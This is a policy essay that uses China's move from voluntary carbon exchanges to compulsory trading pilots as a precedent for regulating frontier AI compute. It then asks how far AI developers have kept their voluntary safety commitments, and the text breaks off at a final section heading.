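# China's Carbon Trading Pilots as a Precedent for Regulating Frontier AI Compute

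## Carbon trading, AI compute and the comparison between them

Emissions trading is a form of environmental regulation in which a government limits the pollution that a group of firms may cause, divides the limit into units, and lets the firms trade them. Three exchanges for voluntary carbon trading opened in China in 2008, but hardly any firms used them. In 2011 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the central government's planning body, authorised seven regional pilots in which large emitters had to take part. A national market began trading in 2021. According to Xinhua's *China's carbon market expands as annual trading volume hits record high* (2026), the national market now covers 3,680 large emitters and about 8.3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, more than 65% of the country's total.

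Some writers now want similar rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. The rules would apply to compute, the calculation used to train or run a model. Some proposals would only require developers to report how much compute they use. Others would ration it, and a few would let developers trade their allowances as power stations trade emission allowances.

### How emissions trading works

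Suppose a power station and a cement works each emit 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and a regulator wants to cut the total from 200 tonnes to 160. It gives each firm 80 allowances, each of which is a right to emit one tonne. At the end of the year, each firm must hand in one allowance for every tonne it has emitted. Cutting emissions costs the power station 50 yuan a tonne and the cement works at least 200.

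Without trade, each firm cuts 20 tonnes, which costs the power station 1,000 yuan and the cement works 4,000, or 5,000 in total. With trade, the power station cuts 40 tonnes for 2,000 yuan and sells its 20 spare allowances to the cement works at, say, 120 yuan each. The power station receives 2,400 yuan, so it gains 400 overall. The cement works pays that 2,400 instead of 4,000 and goes on emitting 100 tonnes. Both firms are better off than without trade, as they would be at any price between 50 and 200 yuan. Total emissions are 60 plus 100 tonnes, which meets the regulator's target of 160, and the total cost of the cuts falls from 5,000 yuan to 2,000.

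Trading moves the cuts to wherever they are cheapest, but the number of allowances sets total emissions. The cement works buys allowances only because it must. If it were free to emit 100 tonnes with only 80 allowances, it would have no commercial reason to spend 2,400 yuan on another 20. If the fine were 100 yuan per missing allowance, paying the fine would be cheaper.

The regulator also has to decide how many allowances each firm gets. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) describes the two usual ways of allocating them for free. Under grandfathering, a firm's allowances equal its past emissions multiplied by a reduction factor below one. This favours firms that polluted more in the past. If the cement works emitted 100 tonnes and the factor is 0.8, it receives 80 allowances. Under benchmarking, a firm's allowances equal its output multiplied by a standard rate of emissions per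 unit, which can be adjusted for particular firms. This favours firms that emit less per unit than the standard. If the cement works makes 100 units and the benchmark is 0.8 tonnes per unit, it again receives 80 allowances.

### Caps, intensity limits and credits

An absolute cap and an intensity limit produce different results when output grows. Suppose the two firms each make 100 units a year and then expand to 125. Under an absolute cap, the regulator still issues 160 allowances, so the firms must make more without increasing their emissions. Under an intensity limit of 0.8 tonnes per unit, it issues 200, because the permitted total rises with output. Emissions per unit are then 20% lower than before the scheme, but the firms' total emissions are the same.

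China has mostly used intensity limits. In a 2013 planning document quoted by the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, the NDRC judged that an absolute cap gives firmer control of emissions in a growing economy but makes cutting them more expensive. It judged that an intensity limit holds costs down in a boom and guards against a glut of allowances and a collapse in their price in a slump. The NDRC noted that most economists prefer an absolute cap, because under an intensity limit the number of allowances isn't known until the year's output figures are out. The official target for the national market is still an intensity target, which Xinhua's *China's national carbon emissions market sees trading volume top 930 mln tonnes* (2026) gives as a cut of around 3% in emissions per unit of product. Absolute caps should arrive by 2027, according to the Center on Global Energy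 Policy at Columbia University.

Credits and allowances are different instruments, although the press often uses the words interchangeably. The regulator issues a limited number of allowances. A credit certifies that a project, such as a wind farm or a replanted forest, has avoided a tonne of emissions. Nobody fixes the number of credits in advance, and each one rests on an estimate of what would have happened without the project. If the regulator in the example lets the cement works hand in ten credits in place of ten allowances, the two firms can emit 170 tonnes between them, and the extra ten tonnes are offset only if that estimate was right. The Chinese pilots therefore accepted credits only up to a limit, which IETA and CDC Climat Research's *China* (2015), a case study by an emissions trading association and a French research group, puts at between 5% and 10% depending on the region.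 The voluntary exchanges of 2008 had no compulsory allowances to sell, and their carbon trade was in credits, bought by firms with no obligation to cut emissions.

### Reporting duties, permits and tradable permits

Three kinds of rule recur in the proposals for AI, and they demand quite different things of a developer.

A reporting duty requires a firm to tell the regulator what it is doing but does not limit what it does. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 imposed one on developers training very large models. President Trump revoked the order when he took office.

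Under a permit system, an activity is unlawful without the regulator's consent. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes such a system for AI, in which only developers who submit to oversight could train potentially risky frontier models. The regulator can attach conditions or refuse a permit, but it need not limit the total amount of activity, and a developer cannot sell its permit to a competitor.

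A tradable permit is a right to a set quantity of an activity, which its holder may sell. A carbon allowance is the standard example. The regulator sets the total amount of the activity, and trading determines who carries it out. The Chinese pilots also required firms to report their emissions, since nobody can check that a firm has handed in enough allowances without knowing how much it emitted. A government can, however, require reporting without rationing the activity.

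### Compute and why regulators look at it

The unit of compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two decimal numbers. FLOP measure a quantity of work, and FLOP per second measure a chip's speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens the quantity to the distance a car has travelled. The numbers are so large that people write them as powers of ten, where 10^26 is ten times 10^25.

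A model uses compute in training and in inference. In training, the developer runs a huge amount of data through the model and adjusts its internal numbers, or parameters, to improve its predictions. In inference, the finished model answers requests. One request takes very little compute compared with a training run, but there are a great many requests. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that an average query to a model with half a trillion parameters takes about 8×10^14 FLOP. At 2.5 billion queries a day, their figure for OpenAI, that comes to 2×10^24 FLOP a day, so fifty days of queries would use as much compute as a training run of 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split roughly equally between inference and R&D.

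"Training compute" can be defined in more than one way. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* explains that most estimates count only the final run of the main training stage, leaving out earlier test runs and later refinement of the model. The European Union's AI Act counts more, including refinement and the generation of artificial training data. Any rule that limits compute or requires developers to report it has to specify which of these activities count.

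Regulators became interested in compute because it can help them estimate a model's capabilities before anyone has tested it. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, and lawmakers worry most about the most capable ones. The same article also lists practical advantages. Developers need compute and can estimate how much they will use before training starts, and outsiders can check the amount afterwards, for instance from the chip-hours that cloud companies bill. Compute is also expensive, so a rule that applies only to very large amounts does not affect universities and small firms. The article recommends using a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply, to select models for closer examination rather than to measure how dangerous they are.

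Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its provider must evaluate it and report serious incidents. Biden's order set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, which no known model had reached when *The Role of Compute Thresholds* appeared, but developers have since passed it. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 FLOP, as the largest known training run. Its *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, frontier training compute rises from the European threshold to the American one in about seventeen months.

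### The Chinese timeline

- 5 August 2008: exchanges open in Beijing and Shanghai on the same day, as Jin reported in *Energy exchanges launched* (2008).
- 25 September 2008: the Tianjin Climate Exchange opens, according to China Law Insight's *Establishment of the Tianjin Climate Exchange* (2009).
- 5 August 2009: the Beijing exchange announces its first voluntary carbon trade, a purchase of 8,026 tonnes that Cao describes in *Is China ready for cap-and-trade?*
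- 29 October 2011: the NDRC approves pilots in Beijing, Tianjin, Shanghai, Chongqing, Shenzhen, Hubei and Guangdong. In the NDRC's *国家发展改革委办公厅关于开展碳排放权交易试点工作的通知* (2011), its notice on pilot emissions trading, it tells them to draft rules, set targets for total emissions, plan how to share these out, and build registries and trading platforms.
- 2012 and 2013: the seven regions write their rules. In June 2012 the NDRC also issues interim rules for voluntary trading in credits.
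- 18 June 2013: Shenzhen opens the first pilot market. Shanghai and Beijing follow in November, Guangdong and Tianjin in December, Hubei in April 2014 and Chongqing in June 2014.
- July 2021: the national market opens for power generation. Steel, cement and aluminium join in 2025, as Dialogue Earth's *China's carbon market set to introduce absolute emissions cap* records.

Some writers give other dates, mostly because they confuse separate events. Those who say the exchanges were founded in 2009 confuse their opening with the start of trading. *Climate Exchange to boost emission trading* (Yu, 2008) reported that the Tianjin exchange already existed and would begin trading the following year. SHINE's *National carbon market in 2016* says the pilots were trading in 2011, when they had only just been approved. Others date the approval to 2012. The NDRC signed its notice in October 2011, but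 news of it spread slowly, and the Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department's *Commercial Information Circular No. 60/2012* (2012) still described it as recent on 20 January 2012.

The differences matter when estimating how quickly a government could do the same for compute. The first compulsory market opened nearly five years after the first exchanges. In the quickest of the seven regions, the first trade came almost twenty months after the order.

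### The argument from precedent

In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, a World Economic Forum article, Christoph writes that AI governance is "stuck where climate policy was before cap-and-trade". Christoph argues that hundreds of companies have signed voluntary safety commitments, but their incentives have not changed. In Christoph's account, carbon markets solved the same problem by finding something measurable to regulate, and compute, which cloud companies already meter and bill, could serve the same purpose for AI. Christoph uses the European Union's carbon market as the example. China looks like a cleaner test, because the same country tried voluntary trading first and compulsory trading afterwards.

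1. Voluntary carbon trading failed because nobody had an obligation to buy.
2. The pilots worked because they were compulsory and because they measured what firms emitted.
3. AI governance is now in the position of the voluntary exchanges, since it relies on what developers choose to promise.
4. Governments can measure and limit compute as they can measure and limit emissions.
5. Governments should therefore make developers report their compute, or should ration it by permit.

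The first two premises are about Chinese history, the third is about AI companies, and the fourth is about a similarity between two physical quantities. "Worked" in the second premise could mean that firms complied and the figures were accurate, or that emissions fell. A pilot might have achieved one without the other.

The "or" in the last line joins two separate conclusions, one about compulsory reporting and one about rationing. To support compulsory reporting, the precedent has to show that a government can get reliable figures from unwilling firms, and the government must have some use for those figures. The pilots could show that the figures are obtainable even if their allowances had turned out to be worthless. Rationing also needs reliable figures, along with a defensible total, a way of dividing it, penalties that cost more than compliance, and a way to stop the activity from moving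 elsewhere. It also needs a reason to think that less compute means less harm. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, so emitting less means less harm, and a regulator can let a power station and a cement works trade freely. Christoph, who favours tradable permits, grants that "compute is not harm", and would have independent evaluators adjust the number of permits a developer needs according to the risk its models pose.

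## Why the voluntary exchanges failed and what led to compulsory pilots

The usual account of how China came to compulsory carbon trading is largely right that voluntary trading failed because nobody had to buy. Its claim that the government made trading compulsory because it learned from this failure is much weaker, since a senior official had already promised pilot trading in August 2009, the month of the Beijing exchange's first carbon sale.

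### The three exchanges and their trades

Beijing and Shanghai competed to open China's first environmental exchange and opened theirs less than two hours apart, according to the Wilson Center's *Carbon Trading in China* (2009). Tianjin opened one seven weeks later. Local governments backed all three. The Tianjin exchange was a joint venture. According to *First Chinese Emission Exchange Opens In Tianjin* (2008), the asset-management arm of China National Petroleum Corporation, a state oil company, held 53%, the Chicago Climate Exchange 25% and the Tianjin Property Rights Exchange 22%.

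None of the voluntary exchanges traded carbon dioxide at first, because government departments were still studying it. They started with sulphur dioxide and water pollutants, which the law required some firms to cut. China Law Insight names three banks, a futures firm and several investment companies among the Tianjin exchange's early members, but no power, steel or cement producer.

When the exchanges turned to carbon, China was the main supplier of credits under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), which let rich countries with emission limits meet them partly by buying credits from projects in countries without limits. China had 396 registered projects by February 2009, and the Wilson Center cites an estimate that they would avoid about 120 million tonnes of emissions a year. The buyers were abroad, because China had no limit under the protocol and its firms therefore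 didn't need credits.

The Beijing exchange took a year to find a Chinese buyer for voluntary credits. In August 2009 Tianping, a car insurer, bought 8,026 tonnes for 277,000 yuan, or about 35 yuan (US$5) a tonne. *Going up in smoke* (Li 2009) traces the credits to the Environmental Defense Fund, which developed them from a campaign to get more people onto public transport during the Beijing Olympics. They had been up for auction since December 2008, using a price from the Chicago exchange because China had no carbon price of its own. Tianping's purchase offset all its emissions from its founding in 2004 to the end of 2008, so it had no need to buy more soon. Two months after the sale, the Beijing exchange's chairman, Xiong Yan, told Cao that it was a one-off.

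Wang Tao (2012) states in *China's Carbon Market Challenge* that none of the three exchanges saw "a single real carbon trade" in its first year. The reported dates of the Tianping sale are consistent with this. Cao reports that the Beijing exchange announced the sale on 5 August 2009, and Li dates the sale itself to 8 August. Both dates fall after the exchange's first year, which began when it opened on 5 August 2008 and ended on 4 August 2009.

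The next sales were also small. In November 2009 Shanghai Jifeng Packaging registered 6,266 credits through the Tianjin exchange to offset eighteen months of its emissions. To make its credits more trustworthy, the Beijing exchange released the Panda Standard, China's first set of rules for voluntary credits, at the Copenhagen climate summit in December 2009. Mayer Brown's *The First Chinese Standard for Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Offset* (2010) lists the standard's main founders as the Beijing exchange, the French carbon exchange BlueNext and the China Forestry Exchange.

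The first sale under the standard came fifteen months later. Peters-Stanley (2011), in *China Transacts First Panda Standard VERs*, reports that Franshion Properties, part of a state-owned group, bought 16,800 credits from a bamboo-planting project in Yunnan at $9.14 a tonne. Although that price was above the average for voluntary forest credits, if below the going rate for CDM credits, the whole sale came to only about $154,000.

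Lo's *Challenges to the Development of Carbon Markets in China* cites a newspaper's figure of three million tonnes traded on the Beijing exchange in its first three years, less than Europe traded in a day. The Tianping and Franshion purchases made up under 1% of that total. Much of the rest was probably credits bound for foreign buyers, since Lo finds few domestic deals outside the CDM. The Chinese buyers known by name were an insurer, a packaging firm and a property company, none of them from the heavy industries that emit most of the carbon.

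### Tianjin's attempt to copy Chicago

The Tianjin exchange had a more ambitious plan, modeled on the Chicago Climate Exchange. Chicago's members joined by choice but were then legally bound to meet an emissions target. A member that missed its target had to buy surplus allowances from one that had beaten its own. This model could in principle have solved the problem Tianping posed for Beijing, since a firm under contract has to cover its emissions every year.

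In September 2009 the Tianjin exchange selected twenty Chinese firms for a first stage, in which they were to sign binding agreements to slow the growth of their emissions but not to reduce the total. By December the scheme had made no real progress. Cao reports that the exchange could not gather data on the firms' past emissions. Without that data, nobody could tell whether growth had slowed. The exchange then seemed to be turning to simple sales of credits, such as the one to Jifeng.

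People at the exchanges disagreed about whether the model suited China. Dai Xiansheng, the Tianjin exchange's chairman, thought China's circumstances were similar enough to America's. He argued that China was reducing emissions even without a cap, and that if American firms cut theirs, Chinese firms would face pressure to do the same. Lin Jian, who managed the Shanghai exchange, objected that many American states had binding targets, which made the legal setting very different. Jeff Huang of the Chicago exchange thought China's target of cutting energy use per unit of GDP by 20% between 2005 and 2010 was already a kind of cap. But that target applied to the whole economy and did not limit how many tonnes any particular firm could emit.

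Events in America supported Lin's view. At the end of 2010 the Chicago exchange announced that it would close its own cap-and-trade market. Wang links the closure to that year's midterm elections, after which a federal climate law had little chance of passing the Senate. If Wang is right, many members had accepted voluntary limits because they expected compulsory ones, and they lost interest when a law became unlikely. Better data might have got the Tianjin scheme started, but the scheme would still have depended on members expecting compulsory limits.

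### A hundred exchanges and a clampdown

Other cities opened exchanges despite the shortage of buyers. Wang puts the number in operation or preparation at 100 by late 2011. Lo counts at least 42 that had formally opened, some of them in small cities and counties. By comparison, a few exchanges handle most of the carbon trade in Europe and America. In Lo's account, local leaders wanted an achievement to show and hoped that speculation would bring money into the local economy. A more sensible motive was that many people expected a large compulsory market eventually, and a city that already had an exchange would be well placed to host it. In the meantime, sellers outnumbered buyers, and Wang writes that speculators quickly took over most of the exchanges.

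Carbon exchanges were a small part of a much wider craze for exchanges. *State Council Restrictions Could Hurt China's Exchanges* (Ni 2011) describes more than 300 of them, trading everything from metals and farm products to art. On the largest art exchange, also in Tianjin, investors paid around one yuan each for shares in twenty artworks initially valued at 434 million yuan in total.

On 11 November 2011 China's cabinet, the State Council, ordered a clean-up of exchanges, complaining of speculation, price manipulation and managers who embezzled their clients' money (State Council, 2011). Exchanges without official approval could no longer divide an asset into equal shares, hold centralised auctions, let buyers resell within five trading days or allow an asset more than 200 owners. The securities regulator was to coordinate the clean-up. Caixin's *Shady Investments, Cloudy Official Response*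 (2011) reported that, under a further draft in December, local governments might have to investigate and punish illegal exchanges themselves.

The decision caused trouble for the pilots before they had begun. Wang points out that carbon allowances trade much like shares, so the State Council had in effect banned the core business of a carbon market. Only thirteen days earlier, the NDRC had told seven regions to set up such markets. The threat seems to have passed by February 2012, when state media reported that the NDRC had designated a Shanghai exchange as a trading platform. Because the NDRC's notice came first, the clampdown cannot have prompted the pilots, though some accounts of the period present the clampdown as the end of the voluntary stage and the start of the compulsory one.

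### Four things the market lacked

Writers on the exchanges give four main reasons for their failure. Nobody had to buy, nothing limited the supply, nobody had reliable emissions data, and the law left unclear who owned a tonne of avoided carbon. Imagining each problem fixed alone helps show how much it mattered.

One reason the voluntary exchanges failed was that firms had no obligation to buy. The best evidence is the contrast with the CDM. Chinese projects sold millions of CDM credits to foreign buyers who had emission limits to meet, while Chinese exchanges struggled to sell a few thousand tonnes to firms that had none. The credits were sometimes similar. Cao reports that the voluntary credits on the Shanghai exchange came mostly from projects that the NDRC had already approved. A United Nations board also vetted CDM credits, which made them easier to trust than a voluntary credit from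 a commuting campaign, but trust can hardly explain such a large gap in sales.

If the government had simply ordered firms to buy a credit for every tonne they emitted, without restricting which credits counted, they would probably have bought very cheap ones. The Wilson Center puts the cost of avoiding a tonne at about $10 for renewable energy and only $0.20 for destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that refrigerant factories produce as waste. At such low prices, a power station would have had little reason to burn less coal. The government would also have needed verifiable figures for each firm's emissions, without which, Wang writes, talk of breaches and penalties is "empty".

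If a regulator had limited the number of credits without requiring anyone to buy them, power stations would still have had no use for them, and their emissions would have stayed the same. The limit might have created trade by attracting people who hoped to resell the credits at a higher price. Scarcity had that effect on the art exchange, where people bought shares in paintings for resale although nobody had to own them.

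A compulsory market works little better than a voluntary one if allowances are not scarce. In 2007 the price of an allowance in the European Union's carbon market fell from 30 euros to a few cents because governments had issued far more allowances than firms needed. This happened even though firms had a legal duty to hold allowances and the market had a working legal framework.

Reliable data is the only single fix that might have produced a small market. If Tianjin's twenty firms had known their past emissions, they could have signed their agreements and begun to trade. Even then, the data would have worked by letting the firms take on an obligation. The exchange also probably could not have obtained the figures by asking. Wang describes state-owned companies that refused to give emissions data even to local governments, calling it "too sensitive", and coal statistics that were often rough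 estimates. An exchange had less power over such companies than a government did.

Chen Hongbo, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told Cao that the ownership of traded emissions was legally uncertain and that independent certification was lacking. Either problem could deter a careful buyer. The Panda Standard provided certification for the farming and forestry projects it covered, but its first sale was still fifteen months away. The pilots later opened without a national law on emissions trading, and Lo describes the programme as an administrative operation with an incomplete legal framework. Firms traded anyway, which suggests that uncertain title can hinder a market without preventing trade.

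Lo adds that Chinese banks took little part in carbon finance and that the state kept control of important prices, including electricity prices. *China's Carbon Emission Trading* (Han, Olsson and colleagues, 2012) raises a similar concern about using a market instrument in an economy whose markets generally did not work well. These are serious problems for an established carbon market, but the voluntary exchanges never developed enough for them to matter much. Having more banks involved would not have helped, because there was nobody for them to lend to.

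The exchanges seem to have failed because nobody had to buy. Chen argued in 2009 that there would be demand only once the government set absolute caps. But an order to buy would not have been enough on its own, because the government also needed emissions data to enforce it and a limit on supply to give the price any effect.

### Why the government chose compulsory trading

*China's development of ETS as a GHG mitigating policy tool* (Heggelund, Stensdal and colleagues, 2019) identifies four causes of the NDRC's 2011 decision to set up the pilots, based on official documents and interviews with officials, academics and consultants. The failure of the voluntary exchanges is not among them.

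The most important reason for the compulsory pilots was the government's own targets. Its plan for 2006 to 2010 called for a 20% cut in energy use per unit of GDP, and the country achieved 19.1%. To do so, Lo recounts, officials rationed electricity and shut inefficient power plants and factories, and by the end of 2010 some provinces were closing so much industry that certain cities had blackouts. In November 2009 the government also promised to cut carbon dioxide emissions per unit of GDP by 40% to 45% between 2005 and 2020, and its plan for 2011 to 2015 required a 17% cut. Officials hoped trading would be a cheaper way to meet these targets.

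The CDM supplied much of the expertise. China hosted about 60% of the world's projects, and thousands of company employees had learned to develop them. Government departments and firms gained practice in counting carbon, and large state companies in power, cement and petrochemicals found they could make money from credits. By 2009 that income looked less secure. The European Union was attaching conditions to Chinese credits for the period after 2012, and the United Nations board turned down ten Chinese wind projects because it doubted that they depended on income from credits. The setback gave China a reason to think about a domestic market, though Heggelund and colleagues don't claim that it built one to replace these sales.

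European officials had also been promoting the idea since 2005, holding workshops and bilateral meetings and showing their Chinese counterparts how the European market worked. Heggelund and colleagues conclude that these efforts mattered most in the early years, when they helped persuade Beijing that a carbon market was feasible. Domestic needs had a more consistent influence. China's earlier trials of sulphur dioxide trading had little influence because their results were poor.

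The last cause was rivalry between ministries over a carbon tax, which had strong supporters of its own.

This account rests partly on interviews from 2015 to 2017, several years after the decision, when the people involved knew that trading had been chosen. They may have remembered the process as more orderly than it was. The dates, however, support Heggelund and colleagues. Li reports that Xie Zhenhua, the NDRC's vice-minister for climate policy, told a committee of China's legislature in August 2009 that the country would carry out pilot carbon trading "in certain areas and in certain sectors". The oldest exchanges were then a year old, and Xiong had not yet admitted that the Tianping sale was a one-off. One of Heggelund's interviewees dates serious consideration of a carbon market to 2009 or 2010. Xiaotang Wang (2013) records in *Red China Going Green* that NDRC officials announced in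 April 2011 that pilots would begin in selected cities and provinces.

The usual story may still be partly right, because Xie did not say in 2009 that the pilots would be compulsory. The decision to have pilots came too early to be a response to the exchanges' failure, but that failure could have influenced the decision to make them compulsory. Chen was arguing for compulsion by the end of that year, and NDRC officials almost certainly knew how little the exchanges sold. But the officials also had other reasons to choose compulsion. The European market they had been studying was compulsory, and they could not rely on volunteers to meet their targets. The failure of the exchanges may have confirmed what they already thought.

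### The carbon tax alternative

Under a carbon tax, the government sets the price of emitting a tonne and firms decide how much to emit, whereas trading with an absolute cap fixes total emissions and leaves the price to the market. China's finance ministry listed a tax as a promising option as early as 2007, and Lo calls it the government's first preference. The environment ministry and the tax authorities also supported a tax, but the NDRC wanted trading.

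Each side favoured the instrument it would run. The finance ministry would have managed a tax, while the NDRC, which already led on climate policy and international negotiations, would run a carbon market. The NDRC was the more powerful body in this field. It also had an effective advocate in Xie, who had overseen the sulphur dioxide trials as head of the environmental agency.

There were also arguments on the merits for choosing a carbon market over a tax. Interviewees told Heggelund and colleagues that firms already paid so many taxes that adding another would be very difficult. Lo puts more weight on foreign policy, since a tax applies only at home, whereas a carbon market can link up with markets elsewhere and give China a say in how they work. Both explanations are plausible, and neither depends on what had happened at the exchanges. The finance ministry still received a new proposal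 for a carbon tax in early 2012, after the NDRC had approved the pilots.

A tax would have avoided some of the exchanges' difficulties because it needs no limited stock of allowances and creates no new property whose ownership could be in doubt. But it needs reliable emissions figures, since a firm that under-reports its emissions underpays. Wang, writing in 2012 when Australia was about to introduce a fixed carbon price, observed that such a system depended on the kind of monitoring that China most needed to improve.

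By 2011 the ministries were arguing about how to make firms pay for their emissions, and voluntary trading was not one of the main options. If the finance ministry had won, China would have moved from voluntary exchanges to a carbon tax, which was also compulsory but involved no trading. As a precedent, the Chinese decision is therefore better evidence for compulsion than for tradable permits, which were chosen partly because of the standing of the ministry that wanted them.

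### What the pilots inherited from the exchanges

Some writers see the exchanges as a preparatory stage and think it a mistake to judge them by their sales. Ecosystem Marketplace's *China Bets on Panda to Take a Bite Out of Land-Use Emissions* (2010) reports that China was presenting its voluntary exchanges as a testing ground for a stricter, compulsory scheme. Mei Dewen, the Beijing exchange's general manager, similarly told Cao that cap-and-trade was a Ferrari, but China was still a country track and needed a tractor first. The Environmental Defense Fund's *China ETS Case Study* (2014) credits voluntary trading with leaving behind technical standards and financial channels, though the fund was not a neutral judge because it had developed the credits that Tianping bought. Lo says that the markets did not function but accepts that they helped build capacity for a national one.

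The case that the voluntary exchanges helped the compulsory pilots is strongest for the trading platforms. According to Wang, all seven pilot regions already had a carbon exchange when the NDRC chose them. The staff had run auctions and registered credits, though only a few, and had worked with foreign partners experienced in carbon trading.

The pilots' technical rules drew more on the CDM. The pilots accepted voluntary credits, and the NDRC's 2012 rules for those credits took most of their methods from the CDM. The Panda Standard had concentrated on farming and forestry, so it was little help in measuring a steelworks' emissions. Lo also cites research finding that private carbon-management firms had no significant effect on how the voluntary market's institutions developed.

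It also seems unlikely that the central government planned the exchanges as a preliminary stage. Cities opened them in competition with one another, and Lo notes that until recently no authority had coordinated them. A planned trial would hardly have needed dozens of exchanges selling the same product with almost no buyers, though the government may have been content to let the cities experiment, as it often is.

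The voluntary exchanges had not done the hardest part of the work, which was collecting firms' historical emissions data. The Tianjin exchange had failed to collect it from twenty firms. The pilot governments needed this data to give out allowances, and they got it by paying for the first checks themselves.

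## Whether voluntary AI safety commitments share the same weakness

Christoph's comparison between AI governance and early climate policy is right about incentives. An AI developer that slows down for safety bears the cost alone, as a Chinese firm did when it bought a carbon credit. But AI companies have signed pledges far more readily than Chinese firms bought credits, partly because a pledge costs little and can benefit the company.

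### What the companies promised

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September and Apple in July 2024. They promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect their models' parameters from theft, reward outsiders who report flaws, and label AI-generated sound and images. They also promised to publish reports on what their models can do, study risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change. The companies said they would keep these commitments until regulations on the same matters came into force, but the White House created no way to check whether they did.

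Twenty companies made stricter promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each would decide in advance what level of risk was intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. Each would also publish a safety framework explaining how it tests its models and what it will do if one proves dangerous. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the twenty had not published one by late 2025, including all three Chinese signatories it names.

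The most recent pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after President Trump's preferred term for AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control: safeguards inside the company, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the other three. The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves.

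### How far they kept their word

The most detailed study of compliance, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), covers the 2023 commitments. It splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two researchers separately scored all sixteen companies on each indicator, using only what each company itself had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

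The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. All sixteen companies had reported their models' capabilities, which they had a commercial reason to do. But eleven scored zero on protecting their models' parameters, where the average was 17%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government.

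Some of the low scores may be unfair. Companies have good reason to keep their security measures secret, and some signatories largely don't develop their own models. The average score of 34% for rewarding outsiders who report flaws is harder to excuse, since a reward scheme only works if people know about it.

Other scores may be too high, because a company got credit for anything that matched a commitment, even if it would have done the same without one. Carbon credits have the same problem. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they changed because of their commitments, which would help show whether the commitments had any effect.

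The safety frameworks that followed the Seoul summit are mostly too vague to tell whether a company has kept to them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve of them against 65 weighted criteria, drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. They measure what companies promise on paper, not whether companies keep those promises.

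A company that adopted the best practices found across the twelve frameworks would score 54%, three times the median, so the comparison with much older industries does not fully explain the low marks. Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as serious as pausing development. Some companies also weakened their commitments in later versions without clearly explaining why. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposes that outsiders check whether companies follow their own frameworks, and notes that Anthropic and G42 had agreed to such reviews.

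Assessments in 2026 were no more encouraging. Seven experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's summer index. Krishan (2026), in *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, reports that Anthropic led in five of the six areas but that the industry was reversing its bans on military use. AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) adds that the industry was failing to address threats to human existence. That month, Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported that leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. The index relies on expert judgement, so its grades are harder to check than yes-or-no scores, but it covers a later period than the other two studies.

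### Anthropic's six-week delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by the evening of the same day (Parekh, *'All Together Now' in AI*, 2026), though Nvidia's Jensen Huang had spoken against the idea two days earlier.

Amodei went further in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to better protect the model's parameters and improve the model's alignment, or how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

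The delay probably does little to slow AI progress, partly because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, says the group thinks this is slightly too low.

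Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help develop better ones. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Lifland's group expects the 14-day wait to postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic keeps it up throughout the period in which AI speeds up its own development. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the same group's model and find that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that researchers would keep using the best existing model during the wait, which is only slightly less capable than the new one.

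All these figures come from one model of a process that nobody has yet seen, so they are rough guides at best. They also do not measure whether Anthropic used the six-week delay for its intended purpose, which was to make its next AI model safer.

Outsiders also can't easily tell whether Anthropic gave anything up. A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suggested that the company might have just finished pretraining other models and be moving on to later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would expose a fake pause. That may be true, but relying on insiders to speak up is a weak form of verification.

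### Who pays and who benefits

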